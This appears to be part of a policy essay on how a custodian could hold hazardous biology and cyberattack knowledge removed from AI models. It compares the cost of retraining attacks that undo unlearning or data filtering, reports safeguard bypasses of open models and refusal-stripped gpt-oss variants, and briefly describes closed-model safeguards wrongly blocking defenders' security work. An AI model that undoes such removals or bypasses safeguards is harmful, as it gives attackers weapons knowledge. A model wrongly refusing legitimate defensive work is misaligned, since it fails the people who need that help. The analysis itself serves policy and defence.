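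Evaluations should score defensive skills separately, including repairing flaws, writing secure code and telling real flaws from false alarms. Only one of the benchmarks that Epoch combined explicitly tests defence, by having models turn reports on attackers' methods into rules for detecting them. A filtered model that failed at exploits but kept nearly all of these defensive skills would be good evidence for a narrow mandate, especially if the gap in attack skill persisted in larger models with better general reasoning.

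## What a custodian would have to hold

How much a custodian has to guard depends on how developers remove the hazardous knowledge. Some methods leave the developer with a full version of the model, while others leave only the removed texts. Guarding a full version achieves little if other people can easily rebuild it by undoing the removal.

The table compares attacks from different experiments by price. At the rates Maiwald and colleagues used for their protein models, 10¹⁸ operations cost about $3.30. The price for LOCUS is based on its likely running time. The other prices are based on the number of operations, either as reported by researchers or as calculated from the size of the model and the amount of text.

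| Method | Parameters | Price of the attack and what it restored | Damage to other abilities | Who has a full version afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCUS unlearning, biology | 8 billion | Under $1 for about three-quarters of the lost score | General scores fell by about 4 per cent | The developer |
| TAR, biology | 8 billion | About $3 for most of the lost score | MMLU fell from 65.7 to 55.0, school mathematics from 74.4 to 4.8 | The developer |
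| Filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, biology | 6.9 billion | About $42 for a disputed share of the lost score | General average changed by −0.6 to +1.8 points | Nobody, unless somebody trains one |
| Document filtering by Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | 1 billion | Under 1 cent to match the unfiltered model's loss | Loss on biology questions rose by 0.44 nats | Nobody, unless somebody trains one |
| The same with suppression | 1 billion | About 4 cents to match the unfiltered model's loss | Loss on biology questions rose by 0.59 nats | Nobody, but the developer needs the removed texts |
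| Filtering by Maiwald and colleagues, viral proteins | 3 billion | $47–79 to match the unfiltered model's loss | Hardly any on other proteins | Nobody, unless somebody trains one |
| GRAM modules, four subjects | 800 million | Under $2 for part of the lost ability | Little | Whoever trained the model |
| OpenAI's partial filter for gpt-oss, biology | 117 billion | Not measured | Not measured | Anyone, if the filter removed as little as it seems |

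### Why the prices are hard to compare

The attacks had different goals. The medical models only had to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did, while the *Deep Ignorance* models had to answer exam questions. The difference between 1 cent and $42 therefore doesn't mean that filtering works thousands of times better for biology than for medicine.

The researchers who tested LOCUS and GRAM gave the attacker only 100 questions or 512 passages, so the low costs they reported are for partial recovery of the removed knowledge. Nobody has measured the cost of recovering the rest. The unlearning method that held up best, by Xiao and colleagues, has no cost estimate because their simulated attacker never had texts on the whole subject.

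Attackers also pay for failed attempts. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack. Forty full runs of the *Deep Ignorance* attack would cost about $1,700, but an attacker could rule out most bad settings with shorter runs.

Larger models cost more to retrain. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If an attacker needed as much text as in *Deep Ignorance* and every parameter took part in every step, one run on a model of that size would cost about $1,900. No one has tried this on a filtered model that large. The nearest real figure comes from a joint report on Chinese open-weight models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee, which puts the computing needed to strip GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand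 dollars. Restoring missing knowledge could cost more, because stripping safeguards only stops a model from refusing.

### Base models, removed texts and modules

A developer that uses unlearning or trained resistance starts with a full version, and usually has several. Companies save copies of a model during pretraining so that they can restart after a fault, and every copy saved after the model has learned virology is a full version. The developer also has good reason to keep one, because a later product may start from the same base model.

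If five companies work this way, the custodian has to either take over all their base models or license and inspect the companies. Taking over the models would mean running much of their business, because their translation and coding products come from the same files. Licensing is less drastic, but it would still give a body set up to guard weapons knowledge a say in how every large developer stores and uses its models.

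Inspectors would also struggle to confirm that a company had deleted its copies. Casper and colleagues describe proof-of-training methods, which would let a developer show cryptographically that a model came from a particular training process, such as one that left out certain data. Producing such a proof for a model trained on trillions of pieces of data currently takes too much computing. Even if it took little, the proof would only show how the company made the published model, and an undeclared copy could still exist on another disk.

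If a developer filters the training data, there may be no full version of the model to guard, only the removed text and the ability to train on it. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed over 30 million documents, many of them probably harmless. A shorter list from a more accurate classifier would be more dangerous, because an attacker could use it almost as is for training. A custodian would want developers to delete such lists or hand them over. But when the documents and the filter's code are both on the public web, someone else can make the list again.

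To serve vaccine researchers, the custodian would still need a model with the missing knowledge. Pretraining an unfiltered model the size of gpt-oss-120b would take more than $8 million of processor time. Training an add-on for a published filtered version, or connecting that version to a database of restricted papers, would cost far less. Of all the arrangements, this one has the narrowest mandate, because the custodian would need only a secure library and a modest set of computers, and developers would only have to filter their data and show that they had done so.

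Making filtered models harder to retrain could widen custody again. The suppression method requires the developer to have the removed papers throughout pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that larger training runs could use the extra steps to cover more of the removed collection. If developers used the method for weapons knowledge, each of them would need the texts that the custodian was supposed to control.

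With removable modules, the trainer has both the full version and the module that restores it from the public version, so the custodian would have to do the training or license the company that does. In principle, the custodian could then keep the module on its own servers while a hospital ran the rest of the model on its own machines. Casper and colleagues discuss this kind of split deployment and warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden part, especially if it is small, and that sending data back and forth slows the model down. The delay would be severe with GRAM because it has a module in every layer, so the hospital and the custodian would have to exchange data once per layer for every word or word fragment.

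### Full models already in circulation

None of these arrangements covers full versions that other developers have already published. Five months after restricting access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similar skill at building exploits. In one test, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

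Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques still got past those controls between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Several groups have estimated how far open models trail closed ones in cyberattack skill. The AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, four to seven months behind. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an Epoch AI index and found a gap of six to seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation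 (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was about as good at cyber tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, and about as capable overall as one released six months earlier.

If these gaps persist, a custodian that took in each new model with exceptional attack skill would be the only one with that level of skill for about half a year. That can still be valuable, and Fasano and colleagues point out that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But the custodian would need a better model every few months to stay ahead, and its advantage would depend on how quickly defenders repaired the flaws it found. It is less clear how much hazardous biology knowledge the open models contain, because their developers often don't disclose what they filtered out.

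Nobody can recall these models, and some are now part of ordinary business. The House committees spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimates that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or has a contract with one, so a custodian trying to find every copy would have no invoices or customer lists to work from.

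The two committee chairs, both Republicans, compare the models with telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American carriers kept buying the equipment after Congress warned against it, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs warn that removing entrenched models would likewise take years and cost billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Models would also be harder to find than radio masts, which inspectors can visit, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

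Researchers can sometimes identify a model's ancestors by comparing weights. Casper and colleagues say that charting all the models on a site such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and that current methods work poorly on models merged from several parents. An attacker's private copy would not be on the site.

The chairs object mainly to dependence on a rival government, and they want American models that companies can download and adapt instead. Reduced versions could meet that demand, since a company like Airbnb can answer guests' questions with a model that lacks dangerous virology knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. That would work for businesses that want a good, cheap model, but someone who wants the hazardous knowledge would keep their copy of the old one.

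The supply of new full models from China could also shrink. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would remove some of a Western custodian's competition but leave the Chinese government or its companies with full versions.

### Novices, funded groups and states

For a lone novice, $100 of computing may be the easiest part of restoring a model. The novice also has to find the right papers, convert them into training data, choose workable settings and judge whether the retrained model's answers are correct. That last step is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be. They also note that experts are better than non-experts at searching the web for answers in their own field. The same may be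 true of models. If so, a model that never learned virology would make poorer use of a search engine, but nobody has tested this directly in large models.

But a novice can skip all these steps once someone more skilled has uploaded a restored version. Özcan and colleagues report that people have produced hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals. Hosting sites could delete restored models, but anyone who had already saved one could still use it.

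A group that can afford a laboratory can also afford a few thousand dollars of computing, but it may not have anyone who knows which papers matter. Removal could force the group to recruit a biologist, which takes time and gives the authorities another chance to notice. If the group already has a biologist, removal might delay it by only a few days. The biologist would still have reason to restore the model's knowledge, because AI agents can speed up an expert's work, as O'Brien found when running experiments with them.

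A state with weapons scientists and its own AI companies can train a model that includes the hazardous knowledge, so removing it from other models hardly affects that state. A single custodian might even help such a state, because its spies would know where to look for the knowledge. A model without the knowledge can be useful even if it stops only amateurs, but the custodian's computers have to withstand a foreign intelligence service.

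Little public evidence shows which of these actors use open models to do harm. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. But Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October and considers this a point against banning open models.

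The two findings concern different models, so they don't contradict each other. The absence of known GLM-5.3 attacks is also weak evidence after little more than a month. Investigators need time to discover a break-in and work out which tools the intruder used, and developers have no records of how their models are used on private computers.

### Open release, restriction and several holders

Some researchers think safeguards can justify releasing a model openly even if they only raise an attacker's costs. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that each safeguard is imperfect but expect a combination to reduce risk substantially. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* suggests that developers could cut out hazardous modules before distributing a model. Their case is strong when the developer would otherwise publish a full version. In that situation, a filter that adds less than 1 per cent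 to the cost of training and stops casual misuse is worth having, even if a $50 attack can defeat it. The case is weaker when the developer would otherwise keep the model on its own servers, because publication is permanent and attacks keep getting cheaper.

Others would restrict whole models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours more caution about open release, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Restriction works even for skills such as finding software flaws, which developers may be unable to remove without damaging the rest of the model. But it takes the whole model away from people who need only its harmless abilities, including a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company.

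Restricting open models would also benefit the companies that sell closed ones, because cheap open models take away their customers. Lawfare repeats a claim by an unnamed source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months, though a single anonymous source is weak evidence. Supporters of open models have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that people need to run them.

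Defenders of open weights see them as a check on concentrated power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls this the clearest argument for open models. Narrow custody partly answers this argument, because everyone could still download, study and change a capable general model. It would not satisfy people who fear that the custodian's list of restricted subjects will grow, or that its monopoly on even one subject gives it too much influence. Casper and colleagues, who include Seger, accept that some models might enable serious misuse if published, others might concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed, and some could be dangerous either way.

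A fourth option is to license several holders. Özcan and colleagues come close to this with a tiered system that sets stricter conditions for more dangerous models and gives the weights of some of them only to verified users. The current arrangement for cyberattack skill has a similar effect, because OpenAI and Anthropic each vet organisations that want their most capable models. A researcher whom one company turns down can apply to the other, and regulators can compare the two companies' performance.

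Each extra holder is another place from which a full version can leak. Suppose every holder has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a copy in any year, and the leaks are independent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 per cent with one holder, 33 per cent with two and 64 per cent with five. A single large custodian might be a more tempting target than any of five smaller ones, which would narrow the difference, but the smaller ones might have weaker security.

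Two holders would end the monopoly, so the added risk from a third or fourth would need a separate justification, such as serving a distant region. The licences would also need technical enforcement. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. A holder that let users download weights would also depend on users obeying the licence.

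### Who decides what to remove

Each developer now decides what to remove from its own models. A custodian can't work on that basis. If one developer removes only work on enhancing viruses while another removes all of virology, the custodian has to guard different knowledge for each, and users can download a model from the first developer that still contains what the second removed.

Somebody therefore has to write one list for everyone, and the custodian is a poor choice because each added subject would give it more staff, money and influence. Özcan and colleagues mention the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a model for expert advice, since its Scientific Advisory Board regularly reviews how new technologies affect the Chemical Weapons Convention. A similar board could propose subjects and a legislature could approve them, leaving the custodian to guard only what is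 on the list. Bloomfield and colleagues' plan for pathogen data separates these roles in much the same way.

The technology does little to limit how many subjects are removed. In a test on children's stories, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* raised the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of text on them the same. The model's general ability stayed about the same, and removing a topic still made the model much worse at it, though this effect weakened slightly as the number of topics grew. A government could use the same method to remove knowledge of encryption, on the grounds that criminals use it, and every public model would become worse at helping people protect their messages. The law would have to set the limit, for instance by requiring a new vote for each subject and letting old approvals expire.

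Changes to the list would also take effect slowly. Adding a subject doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded. Removing a subject requires developers to train the missing knowledge back into the public version, or to release the module if they kept it.

The board would also have to decide how much of the list to publish. A detailed description of the removed texts would show attackers what to collect, while a secret list would keep outsiders from noticing if officials removed something for political reasons. One compromise is to publish the subjects and let cleared reviewers from outside the government inspect the documents.

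### When defenders need the custodian

Defenders have already had trouble getting help from closed models. After OpenAI accidentally caused a cyberattack on Hugging Face, closed models failed to help Hugging Face defend itself, and it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. Fable 5's safeguards also flagged a request by the letter's author for a security scan of a program called OpenWorker. *When guardrails go wrong* treats the Hugging Face incident as a clear example of open models making defence easier.

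A custodian could avoid some of these refusals, because it would know its users and could switch off the safeguards for them. But a company under attack needs help within hours, and checking a new applicant might take weeks. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had published it. If a custodian had held every model as capable as that one, Hugging Face would have had to wait for the custodian's decision.

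The same problem could arise in an outbreak. A hospital laboratory that had never needed restricted virology might suddenly have to know which mutations make a new strain resistant to treatment. The custodian would need to approve likely users in advance, answer urgent requests within a fixed time, and give refused applicants a quick appeal to someone outside the organisation. It would also need a second site, because a fire or cyberattack at a single site would cut off every defender.

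In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the debate has to move beyond keeping frontier models from attackers. The open models already in circulation support that view for software, since defenders have to prepare for attackers who have them. The argument is weaker for biology, which has no equivalent of a quick software patch, and where a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

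A sole custodian would also learn a lot about its users. Banks would send it their code to check for flaws, and vaccine laboratories would reveal which strains worried them. Its records could become a list of unrepaired weaknesses across a country, as valuable to a thief as the model itself. The custodian could limit this risk by deleting requests soon after answering them, but it would then have fewer records for detecting an approved user planning an attack.
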